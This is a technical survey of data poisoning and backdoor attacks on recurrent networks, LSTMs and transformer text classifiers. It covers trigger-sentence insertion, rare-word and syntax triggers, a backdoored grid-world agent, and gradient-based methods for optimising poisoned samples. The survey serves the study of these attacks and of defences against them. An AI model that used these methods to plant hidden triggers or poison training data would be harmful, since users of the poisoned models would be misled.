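# Data poisoning attacks on recurrent neural networks and sequence models

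## Sequence models and what a poisoning attacker controls

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its outputs fit a large collection of samples. Anyone who can add or alter samples in that collection can therefore change what the model learns. Poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, an input altered at test time to make a trained model err, because the tampering happens before the model goes into use.

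Much of the early work on deep networks concerned images, and models of sequences (sentences, recordings, series of measurements) came later. Dai and Chen (2019) poisoned a classifier of film reviews in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, and noted that researchers had studied such attacks mainly on image networks. Much of the difference with sequences comes from how these models carry information from one position to the next.

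### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time. In text the element is a token, a word or piece of a word, which the model first turns into a vector $x_t$, where $t$ is the position. After each element the network computes a new hidden state $h_t$, the vector in which it carries forward what it has read so far. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, give the simplest version in two equations:

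$$h_t = \sigma(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{yh}h_t + b_y)$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are parameters, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network uses the same parameters at every position, whether a review has ten words or five hundred. A classifier usually bases its decision on the last hidden state. In a network that reads only forwards, the first word's influence on that decision must pass through every hidden state in between.

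Training needs the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the error would change if each parameter moved a little. To compute it, one unfolds the network over time: a network run for $T$ steps is the same as a deep network with $T$ layers that share their weights, and ordinary backpropagation works on that. This is backpropagation through time. (Some authors say "unrolling" for this. Papers on poisoning use that word for something else, writing out a few steps of *training* so that a gradient can pass through them.) Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the error $E_t$ at step $t$ as a sum of products. With $\theta$ for all the parameters together, it reads:

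$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters on the hidden state at step $k$, with the previous state held fixed. The product in the middle carries the error back from step $t$ to step $k$, with one factor for each step, and it can make gradients vanish or explode. For a single linear unit with recurrent weight $w$, the product is $w^{t-k}$. Over 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 leaves about 0.005 of the original effect, while a weight of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. Pascanu and colleagues deal with exploding gradients by clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its length passes a threshold. Truncating the backward pass after a fixed number of steps also helps, but the network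 then cannot learn links longer than the cut-off.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, attacked the vanishing half of the problem with a new kind of unit, the LSTM. Beside the hidden state it keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and it controls access to that vector with gates. In the form now standard, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

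$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g_t$ enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and a value near zero erases nearly all of it. The output gate $o_t$ determines whether the cell influences the output at the current step (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

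The forget gate was added in 2000. In the original design, the cell always kept its old content in full, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the network could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. With the gate, the derivative along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ is $f_t$. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99, about 60 per cent of an effect remains after 50 steps, compared with the half of one per cent above. A trained LSTM can thus retain a phrase across a long review, and the equations don't limit this to relevant phrases.

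Other sequence models handle the past differently. An encoder-decoder model uses one network to read the source sentence and another to write the output, and the decoder takes each word it produces as its next input. Transformers drop the recurrence. Their attention layers store a key and a value vector for every earlier token and use all of them at each step, so they can access early tokens directly. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) lists Mamba and RWKV among current designs that return to a compressed state, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes hybrid language models that interleave such layers with a smaller number of attention layers. In speech recognition, "hybrid" instead refers to a system that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, a table of states and permitted transitions that encodes how words sound and follow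 one another. *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network scores these states for short overlapping frames of audio, and a decoder then finds the most probable path through them and converts it to words.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) is about short inputs that overwrite a trained model's hidden state at test time. Despite the name, these attacks are not data poisoning in the sense used below, because they don't change the training data.

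### The attack in one notation

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, write $D_{clean}$ for the samples that the attacker leaves alone and $D_{poison}$ for the poisoned ones, those the attacker has added or altered. The victim trains on both together and minimises the training loss $L_{train}$:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{train}(D_{clean} \cup D_{poison};\ \theta)$$

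The attacker has a different loss, $L_{adv}$, measured on a set $D_{adv}$ of inputs paired with the outputs the attacker wants. The attacker chooses $D_{poison}$ so that $L_{adv}(D_{adv};\ \theta^{*})$ is low after the victim's training. Each candidate $D_{poison}$ leads to a different $\theta^{*}$, so this is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

In the formula, the attacker controls only the poisoned samples. The victim controls the other samples, the loss, the random starting values and the order in which training visits the data. Even the poisoned samples may be only partly under the attacker's control. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only the labels, only the inputs, or both. An attacker who can't influence the labelling needs clean-label samples, whose labels still look correct to a person. *A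 Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, which the literature often conflates. In model poisoning, the attacker runs or modifies the training and hands over a finished model. This gives the attacker much more control, so a success rate from model poisoning is weak evidence of what someone can do with data alone.

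Getting samples into a training set is often easy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a passive route, in which the attacker posts material on the web and waits for a scraper to collect it, and an active route, in which the attacker sends samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Federated learning adds a third route because participants train on their own devices and send updates to a central server. Speech corpora often come from crowd-sourcing or open repositories, and nobody listens to all of their thousands or millions of recordings. Large language models take in data at every stage of training, from pre-training on scraped text to fine-tuning and preference alignment.

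Wallace and colleagues cite two real-world attacks, on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and call both unsophisticated. These attacks are good evidence that outsiders can reach training data, but they don't show that anyone has used the optimised samples that most research papers study.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The crudest aim is to lower the model's accuracy overall. In the notation above, $D_{adv}$ is a broad sample of ordinary inputs, and the attacker wants the model to make more errors on it. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of SpamBayes, a spam filter that counts words. If messages labelled as spam contain many words from legitimate mail, the filter gives legitimate mail higher spam scores. Such damage is hard to hide because the victim can test the model on private data before using it.

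Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on one chosen input and should leave its other outputs unchanged. $D_{adv}$ then contains only that input, paired with the wrong output the attacker wants. Aghakhani and colleagues, for instance, want one recording of the word EIGHT to be transcribed as NINE. The attacker does not alter the recording, so the input contains nothing unusual to detect at test time.

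A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other pattern, and $D_{adv}$ consists of many different inputs that all contain it. Usually the attacker has to insert the trigger into the model's inputs, which requires access to them as well as to the training data. But Wallace and colleagues use the title of a James Bond film as a trigger, which ordinary reviewers type without the attacker's help.

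Terminology varies between papers. Fendley and colleagues call an attack on a classifier "targeted" when it aims to produce a chosen wrong label, regardless of the input. A backdoor can therefore be targeted in their sense without counting as targeted poisoning as defined here.

How well the attacker can choose $D_{poison}$ depends on what the attacker knows. In the extreme case, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's architecture, parameters and training set. Zhao and colleagues treat this more as a worst-case benchmark than as a realistic situation. It is also a slightly odd idea for poisoning, because the final parameters do not exist yet when the attacker makes the samples, and the samples help to determine them. Full knowledge can therefore only mean knowing the starting parameters, the other training data and the training procedure. It is least far-fetched when the victim fine-tunes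 a public model, because anyone can download the starting parameters.

It is more plausible to assume that the attacker knows only the architecture. Wallace and colleagues argue that an attacker can probably guess it, because transformers are standard in translation. Since the victim's parameters are unknown, the attacker trains surrogate models to stand in for the victim's. Wallace and colleagues optimise each sample against several surrogates at once, taken from different random seeds and stages of training, and then test it on new models trained from other seeds. This is a fair test of whether the samples work when the parameters are unknown, but it does not show that they would work on a different architecture.

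Dai and Chen assume an even weaker attacker, who has a small part of the training data and doesn't know the model or the training algorithm. This is enough because their method only inserts a fixed sentence and changes the label, which requires no gradients. They call this setting "black-box", but Zhao and colleagues use the term for attackers who also lack the training data and typically learn about the model by querying it. Attackers who know only some details of the victim's model are also common. For example, Aghakhani and colleagues hide the neural network's architecture from the attacker but assume that the victim builds the language model with the same settings as the attacker.

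### Measuring an attack

Three numbers recur in almost every experiment.

**Attack success rate** is the share of test inputs chosen by the attacker on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues put the film title into 100 negative sentences and found that a poisoned classifier labelled 49 of them positive, a rate of 49 per cent. This rate has to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which they also report, because any classifier gets some sentences wrong. Targeted poisoning has only one test input, so a single attack either works or fails. Measuring a rate then requires repeating the whole attack, including training, for different targets.

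**Accuracy on clean inputs** shows whether the victim would notice the attack. In the same experiments, it fell from 94.8 to 94.7 per cent at most, which is about one extra mistake per thousand sentences. Accuracy doesn't apply when the output is free text, so researchers use substitutes such as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text.

**Poisoning rate** is the number of poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set. Wallace and colleagues added 50 samples to 67,439, which gives 50/67,489, or about 0.07 per cent. Dai and Chen divide by the number of clean samples only. For 100 poisoned reviews added to 10,000 clean ones, their formula gives 1 per cent, while the share of the whole set is 0.99 per cent, so the choice of denominator hardly matters at low rates. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, their formula would give 100 per cent and the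 share of the whole set would be 50 per cent. The unit can matter more, because work on speech may count seconds of audio and work on language models may count tokens.

The first of these measures needs a broader definition to cover attacks on generated text. Fendley and colleagues therefore define it as the average, over the attacker's test inputs, of a success function $F$ that takes any value from 0 to 1. For a classifier, $F$ is 1 when the label is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. For a summariser, $F$ might score how insulting the summary is, so the result would depend on the scorer.

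### What changes when the data are sequences

An attacker can follow a gradient on an image by shifting each pixel slightly. Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so changing one means replacing it with another. A gradient can guide the choice of replacement but cannot be applied directly. Discreteness also makes clean-label samples harder to produce. A faint change to an image leaves its label correct, but Fendley and colleagues observe that inserting the single word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Audio is easier in this respect because a waveform can change by very small amounts.

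Sequences vary in length, so a trigger in a review may appear anywhere, whereas a trigger in an image can sit in the same corner every time. Dai and Chen therefore insert theirs at random positions in the poisoned samples. In speech, a word that the hidden Markov model describes with three states may stretch over six frames in more than one valid way, and the attacker has to choose one as the target.

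The trigger's distance from the end of the text also matters. In a recurrent classifier, a trigger near the start of a long text has to change the hidden state in a way that lasts until the last word. During training, the error signal that ties the false label to the trigger has to travel back over the same distance, through the product of factors described earlier. A backdoor whose trigger lies far from the end of the text should therefore be harder to plant in a simple recurrent network than in an LSTM, which preserves information and error signals over longer distances.

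Finally, the output may itself be a sequence, in which case the attacker may need to cause several errors, not just the one needed against an image classifier. For a hybrid recogniser to output NINE in place of EIGHT, the neural network has to assign wrong states to a whole run of frames, and the resulting path must still be the decoder's most probable one. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore treat a one-word change as a series of separate misclassifications. Wallace and colleagues found translation much harder to poison than sentiment analysis, and suggest that the near one-to-one relation between source and target words is difficult to break. A decoder that takes in its own output may help the attacker, because one wrong word becomes part of the input for everything after it.

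## Trigger attacks on LSTM networks

Dai and Chen's attack on film reviews shows that an attacker can easily plant a backdoor in an LSTM. The attack needs only a fixed sentence and changed labels.

### A fixed sentence in film reviews

The attacker wants the LSTM to classify negative reviews that contain the trigger as positive. The attacker first chooses a trigger sentence that fits almost any review and has little bearing on its verdict. The shortest in the experiments is "I watched this 3D movie". The attacker then picks negative training reviews at random, inserts the sentence into each at a random position, changes the label to positive and adds the results to the training set. The victim then trains the model on this set as usual.

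The random position can fall between any two words, so the trigger often splits another sentence. This makes the poisoned samples look odd, but the varying position keeps the network from associating the trigger with one place. At test time the attacker can put the trigger between two sentences, where it reads naturally. The attacker adds the poisoned samples without replacing the originals, so the training set contains pairs of reviews that are identical except for the trigger and have opposite labels. To fit both reviews in a pair, the network has to respond to the trigger.

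Dai and Chen used 20,000 IMDB reviews of under 500 words, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with 128 hidden units, in which one LSTM reads the review forwards and another reads it backwards. They made 50 to 500 poisoned samples with triggers of 5, 10 and 15 words, ran every combination five times and averaged the results. For each trigger, they measured attack success on 300 negative test reviews with the trigger inserted.

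| Poisoned samples (rate) | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The paper's main result, around 95 per cent success at a 1 per cent poisoning rate, holds only for the 15-word trigger. The 5-word trigger reaches 82 per cent at that rate. At poisoning rates of 2 per cent and above, the triggers' success rates are hard to distinguish, since one percentage point is only three of 300 reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5 per cent without poisoning and between 83.5 and 84.4 per cent with it.

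The table gives no success rate for the unpoisoned model, which makes the low success rates harder to interpret. The unpoisoned model misclassifies 15.5 per cent of test reviews. If it errs equally often on negative reviews, it would label about 46 of the 300 as positive without any backdoor. A success rate of 57.5 per cent would then mean that the poisoning flipped only about half of the reviews the model would otherwise have classified correctly. The same correction lowers the 95.5 per cent figure by less than one point.

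Even this correction is rough, because the trigger might also affect an unpoisoned model. The 15-word trigger mentions "the best cinema nearby", and "best" is a word readers expect in positive reviews. Dai and Chen attribute the higher success of longer triggers to their length, but the three trigger sentences also differ in content. Running the unpoisoned model on the same 300 reviews would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of content.

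The attack also works on other datasets. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), a follow-up on keyword-based detection, used six trigger sentences on each of four datasets to produce 24 LSTMs with backdoors. It set the poisoning rates high enough for every attack to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, so the results do not show how little poisoned data an attack needs.

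### How a trigger acts many steps later

How long a trigger's effect lasts in the cell state depends on the forget gate. Of the contribution $i_s \odot g_s$ that the network adds at step $s$, the part that survives along the direct path after $k$ more steps is

$$\left(\prod_{j=s+1}^{s+k} f_j\right) \odot i_s \odot g_s$$

With a constant forget gate of 0.99, 13 per cent of a trigger's contribution to the cell state remains after 200 steps. With 0.999, 82 per cent remains after the same number of steps, while with 0.95 only 8 per cent remains after 50 steps and almost none after 200. Small changes in the gate therefore determine whether a trigger near the start of a long review can still have an effect at the end.

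The gates work separately on each entry of the cell state, so a few entries with forget gates close to 1 are enough to preserve the trigger's effect. The layers after the LSTM can also give a large weight to the small part of that effect that remains. However, it has to outweigh what later words write into the same entries, and in a negative review many of those words have the opposite effect. The backdoor works best if the input gate stays nearly closed for these entries until the trigger appears, and closes again afterwards.

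Longer triggers might work better because the contributions of their words accumulate in the LSTM's cell state. If each trigger word adds the same amount to an entry whose forget gate is 0.99, the entry holds 4.9 times one word's contribution after a 5-word trigger and 14 times after a 15-word trigger. But an LSTM could also use its hidden state to recognise the phrase and write a single large value at the end. Dai and Chen did not examine the gates, so their results fit either explanation.

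A bidirectional LSTM shortens the distance between a trigger and the nearest final state. A trigger near the start of a review is far from the end of the forward reading but close to the end of the backward one. If the classifier receives the final states of both readings, the middle is the hardest place for a trigger, because in a 400-word review it is about 200 steps from either end. Dai and Chen do not break down their results by trigger position.

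Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, tested the effect of position with triggers that altered the characters of a single word. In an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, changing one character succeeded 100 per cent of the time in the last word, 89.5 per cent in the first and 71.8 per cent in a middle word. Changing three characters succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time at all three positions, so position mattered mainly when the trigger was weak. The advantage of the last word fits the account of decay above, but if the network read only forwards, the first word should have done worst. The poor result in the middle would fit a bidirectional network, though Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as a standard LSTM.

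### A hidden policy in a grid world

When a network chooses an action at every step, rather than classifying a review once, a trigger that persists in its state can change everything it does afterwards. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built an example using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

Their agent crosses a grid from the bottom row to a destination in the top right corner, avoiding holes on the way. It observes only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so it has to remember what it has passed. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a two-layer LSTM with 64 and 32 units. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for one time step. The attacker wants the agent to head for the top left corner from then on, although the patch never returns.

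To train this behaviour, Yang and colleagues alternated between two versions of the environment. In the normal version, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the user's destination and −1 for falling into a hole. In the other version, the trigger appeared at a random step, and from then on the rewards depended on the attacker's destination. The training program more often selected the version in which the agent was doing worse.

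The attacker here controls the environment, the rewards and the training schedule, then delivers a finished model, perhaps through a model marketplace or as a contractor. Fendley and colleagues classify this kind of access as model poisoning. The experiment shows that an LSTM can learn two policies and switch between them after one observation, but it does not show that poisoned samples alone could teach it the second policy.

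On the grids used for training, with 17 squares a side and 30 holes, the backdoored agent performed about as well as a clean one when no trigger appeared, with success rates of 94.8 and 93.4 per cent for the two agents. (Yang and colleagues attribute both figures to the backdoored agent, presumably by mistake.) Results varied more on other grids. With the trigger, the agent reached the attacker's destination in over 99 per cent of trials on a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, but in only 55 per cent on a 7-by-7 grid with 7 holes. Yang and colleagues suggest that on small grids the cell state does not have time to settle after the trigger.

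Yang and colleagues also recorded the network's internal states in 350 runs of each kind, with the trigger always at step 12. In both the clean and the backdoored agent, some units reacted briefly to the patch and others did not react. Only the backdoored agent had units that moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers overwrote the values of some of these units during a run, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. This is better evidence than the recordings alone because it shows that the lasting values affect where the agent goes. Yang and colleagues infer that an LSTM probably stores such long-term information in very few cells.

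The hidden policy sometimes started without a trigger. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, the clean agent always reached the user's destination, while the backdoored agent always went to the attacker's. An empty grid is the same in every trial, so these 1,000 failures count as a single result. But the backdoored agent also did worse without a trigger on 27-by-27 grids with 27 randomly placed holes, succeeding in only 79.5 per cent of trials, against 99.8 per cent for the clean agent.

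In the empty grid, the cells that seemed to store the destination left their normal range between about steps 23 and 30. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the gates malfunctioned on a sequence of observations unlike those in training. An input gate that suddenly opens could write a false trace of the trigger. A forget gate that drops to a small value could erase a real trace, which would explain the accidental deactivation they also observed. They present recordings of the hidden and cell states but not of the gates, so the mechanism remains a guess.

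An attacker can reduce accidental activations by penalising them heavily or by training on more varied grids. Yang and colleagues expect the penalty to make the agent miss some real triggers.

### LSTMs and transformers under the same triggers

Later researchers have treated fixed-phrase insertion mainly as a reference point. *BITE* (2022) leaves Dai and Chen's method out of its comparisons because the method's success is already saturated and it makes no attempt at stealth. But *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses a fixed phrase as one of three test attacks. It places the phrase at the end of the text, so a network that reads forwards has to retain the phrase's effect over few, if any, later words.

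*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful experiment for comparing architectures directly. It attacked a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a pretrained transformer, on sentiment, offensive-language and news-topic classification. The three attacks were Dai and Chen's method, a method that inserts rare words, and a new method whose trigger is a sentence structure. In the new method, a paraphrasing model rewrites each chosen sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause. The ranges below cover the three tasks at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent.

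| Trigger | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One to five rare words | 94.1–98.2% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 98.8–100% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 93.1–98.5% | 98.2–99.9% |

BERT was at least as easy to attack as the LSTM in every case, but the gaps were small. Qi and colleagues had chosen poisoning rates that made the attacks as successful as possible while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points. Nearly every attack succeeds at such rates, so a real difference in vulnerability would be hard to see. The texts also averaged only 19 to 38 words, so the experiment hardly tests whether an LSTM can retain a trigger over a long distance.

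Qi and colleagues suspected that the LSTM did worse on sentence structure because it represents syntax less well. To check, they froze each poisoned model and trained a classifier on top of it to identify the paraphrased sentences. The classifier was 78 per cent accurate with the LSTM and 97 per cent with BERT. They conclude that more powerful models may be more susceptible to backdoors, and say that these accuracies are proportional to attack success. Their figures don't quite support that proportionality. A third model, a poisoned BERT with further fine-tuning on clean data, scored 93 per cent on the syntax test, but the attack succeeded slightly less often against it (91.5 per cent) than against the LSTM (93.1 per cent) on the sentiment data. The clean fine-tuning may have weakened the link between trigger and label while leaving the model's representation of syntax mostly intact.

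The same work casts doubt on Dai and Chen's description of their attack as stealthy. Human annotators looked for 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 normal ones. Their F1 score was 87 out of 100 for inserted sentences and 10 for the sentence-structure trigger. F1 combines the share of poisoned sentences they caught with the share of flagged sentences that were actually poisoned. However, the annotators judged single sentences, and an inserted sentence is probably easier to miss in a review of several hundred words.

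Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, found a much sharper difference between architectures. They inserted a phrase that praises a male actor as "powerful" into training reviews and labelled these negative. At a 1 per cent poisoning rate on IMDB, the attack succeeded every time against BERT and never against the LSTM or RoBERTa, another pretrained transformer. From 3 per cent, it succeeded every time against all three. On the shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), it succeeded every time against both transformers at 1 per cent, but never against the LSTM, even at 15 per cent.

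Such all-or-nothing results need some caution. Almost all the success rates that Yavuz and Gursoy report are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that they tested each attack on only 33 reviews. The zeros are also odd, because an LSTM with about 78 per cent accuracy on SST should label a few positive texts negative even without a backdoor, unless the praise in the trigger pushes them all back to positive.

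The choice of trigger word mattered too. "Strong" occurs 1,681 times in the IMDB data, and with it a 5 per cent poisoning rate gave at most 12 per cent success against the LSTM. "Powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" are rarer, and each gave 100 per cent. A common word appears in many clean reviews with correct labels, which weaken the false association. Qi and colleagues saw the same effect when they used sentence structures as triggers against BERT: success on validation data rose from 89 per cent for the most common structure they tried to 97 per cent for the rarest. A complete sentence such as Dai and Chen's has an advantage because its exact sequence of words seldom occurs in clean reviews, even if each word is common.

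The zero success rate on SST cannot be a general property of LSTMs. Qi and colleagues drew their sentiment data from the same treebank, and a fixed trigger sentence succeeded against their LSTM in 98.8 per cent of cases at a 20 per cent poisoning rate. Their network had two layers of 1,024 units, whereas Yavuz and Gursoy's had one layer of 32 and no pretraining. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, warns that comparisons between BERT and LSTM classifiers mean little unless researchers have chosen the best settings for each. Here the transformers were also pretrained on large amounts of text, so even careful tuning would not isolate the effect of recurrence. An experiment that did so would have to give both architectures the same pretraining and vary the distance between the trigger and the end of the text.

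## Using gradients to estimate what a poisoned sample will do

In Dai and Chen's attack, the network learns the link between a fixed sentence and a wrong label by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to predict how the poisoned samples will affect training. An attacker who has to keep the labels correct, or who wants to leave the trigger out of the poisoned samples, can't rely on this and needs a way to tell good candidate samples from bad ones. The usual tool is a gradient, which estimates how the attacker's loss after training would change if the sample changed a little.

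### The bilevel problem

The attacker looks for the $D_{poison}$ that minimises $L_{adv}(D_{adv};\ \theta^{*})$, where $\theta^{*}$ are the parameters that the victim's training produces. The poisoned samples affect this loss only through $\theta^{*}$, so the attacker has to train a whole model to evaluate one candidate exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, a ten-token sample has about 500,000 possible single-token replacements, so finding the best one this way would take about 500,000 training runs.

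Even a full training run can't determine exactly how a poisoned sample will affect a neural network. Training can produce many different parameters, depending on the random starting values and the order of the data, and it usually stops before it reaches a minimum of the loss. Researchers therefore use approximations, which differ mainly in how much of the victim's training they model.

### One training step

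The simplest approximation treats the victim's training as a single step of gradient descent. Let $x$ be the poisoned sample as a vector (for text, the vectors of its tokens), $\theta$ the current parameters and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{train}(x;\theta)$$

The clean samples also contribute to $L_{train}$, but their part doesn't depend on $x$. The attacker uses $\theta'$ in place of $\theta^{*}$ and applies the chain rule:

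$$\nabla_x L_{adv}(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta')$$

The old parameters $\theta$ don't depend on $x$ either, so only the gradient term in the step contributes to $\partial\theta'/\partial x$:

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x} = -\eta M, \qquad M = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\nabla_\theta L_{train}(x;\theta)$$

$$\nabla_x L_{adv}(\theta') = -\eta M^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta')$$

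$M$ is the mixed second derivative of $L_{train}$. We differentiate first with respect to the parameters, because the victim's step uses that gradient, and then with respect to the sample, because the attacker wants to know how changing the sample would change the step.

$M$ has a row for every parameter and a column for every number in $x$, so it is far too large to write out for a real network. The attacker can avoid writing it out by computing $v = \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta')$, holding $v$ fixed, and taking its dot product with $\nabla_\theta L_{train}$. The gradient of this dot product with respect to $x$ is $M^{\top}v$, and computing it requires one more backward pass, through the computation of the training gradient.

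A model with one parameter shows the whole calculation. Let

$$L_{train} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x - 1)^2, \qquad L_{adv} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$$

with $\theta = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $x = 1$. The training gradient is $(\theta x - 1)x = -1$, so the step gives $\theta' = 0.1$, and $L_{adv}$ falls from 0.5 to 0.405. The mixed derivative is $2\theta x - 1 = -1$, and the slope of $L_{adv}$ at $\theta'$ is $-0.9$. The gradient in $x$ is therefore $-0.1 \times (-1) \times (-0.9) = -0.09$. It predicts that raising $x$ from 1 to 2 would lower $L_{adv}$ to 0.315. Repeating the step with $x = 2$ gives $\theta' = 0.2$ and a true value of 0.32, so the linear estimate is off by only 0.005.

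But the victim takes more than one step. With $x = 1$, training eventually brings $\theta$ to 1 and $L_{adv}$ to 0. With $x = 2$, it brings $\theta$ to 0.5 and leaves $L_{adv}$ at 0.125. The larger $x$ is better for the attacker for the first six steps and worse from the seventh step on. Following an accurate one-step gradient can therefore make the attack worse.

Wallace and colleagues used the one-step approximation to poison text models. Because a victim trains on random batches, they placed the poisoned sample in several batches of clean samples and averaged the gradient over them. Together with their use of several surrogate models, this covers more of the victim's training path than a single $\theta$ does, but it still ignores how successive steps build on each other. Their attack with the film title succeeded 49 per cent of the time, so even this crude estimate can be useful. The classifier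 was a pretrained transformer, and fine-tuning probably moved its parameters less than training from scratch would have, which makes a one-step estimate more accurate.

### The same step in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, the training gradient already comes from backpropagation through time, so to compute $M$, the attacker has to differentiate through both the training step and the time steps inside it.

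A single linear unit makes this explicit. Let $h_t = w h_{t-1} + u x_t$ with $h_0 = 0$, and let the victim minimise $L = (h_T - y)^2/2$, where $y$ is the correct output. For the recurrent weight $w$ and the input at position $k$, the mixed derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\, \partial x_k} = u\left[w^{T-k}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial w} + (T-k)\,w^{T-k-1}(h_T - y)\right]$$

The first term arises because $x_k$ changes the final error, and the second because $x_k$ changes how strongly $h_T$ responds to $w$. Both contain powers of $w$ that depend on the distance to the end of the sequence. For $w = 0.9$, the factor $w^{T-k}$ shrinks with distance, as in ordinary backpropagation through time. The factor $(T-k)w^{T-k-1}$ first rises, to about 3.9 at ten steps, then falls to 0.29 at 50 and almost to zero at 200. In a simple recurrent network, the attacker's gradient with respect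 to early tokens is therefore nearly zero. This effect should be weaker in an LSTM with forget gates close to 1.

If $w$ is greater than 1, these factors can explode instead, and a victim who clips gradients will take a shorter step than the formula assumes. An attacker who knows this can include the clipping in the calculation. While clipping is active, the batch gradient's direction affects the step, but its magnitude does not.

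Differentiating twice also takes more memory, because the computer must store intermediate values from the forward and backward passes at every position. Wallace and colleagues worked with transformers, so their results don't show how well the one-step estimate holds for a recurrent network.

### Running training in reverse

An attacker can follow the victim's training for longer by differentiating through $T$ steps. After these steps, the backward calculation starts with $v_T = \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta_T)$ and a gradient $g = 0$. For $t = T-1$ down to 0, it repeats two updates:

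$$g \leftarrow g - \eta M_t^{\top} v_{t+1}$$

$$v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, v_{t+1}$$

$M_t$ is the mixed derivative at step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{train}$ with respect to the parameters. The first update adds the effect that $x$ had through that step. The second carries the attacker's gradient one step further back. The procedure has the same structure as backpropagation through time, with the parameters in place of the hidden state and training steps in place of tokens. Its product of factors can vanish or explode in the same way.

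Following more steps corrects the mistake in the one-parameter example. At $x = 2$, the gradient is −0.08 after one step and −0.012 after three, so an attacker using either would increase $x$ further. After four steps it is +0.025, so the attacker would correctly decrease $x$.

Storing the parameters from every step would take 400 gigabytes for a model with 100 million four-byte parameters trained for 1,000 steps. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided this by starting from the final parameters and adding each gradient step back to recover the parameters before it. Computing one gradient for the attacker then takes time proportional to $T$, and memory that doesn't grow with $T$. The method requires smooth updates, and the attacker has to know the training procedure well enough to reverse it.

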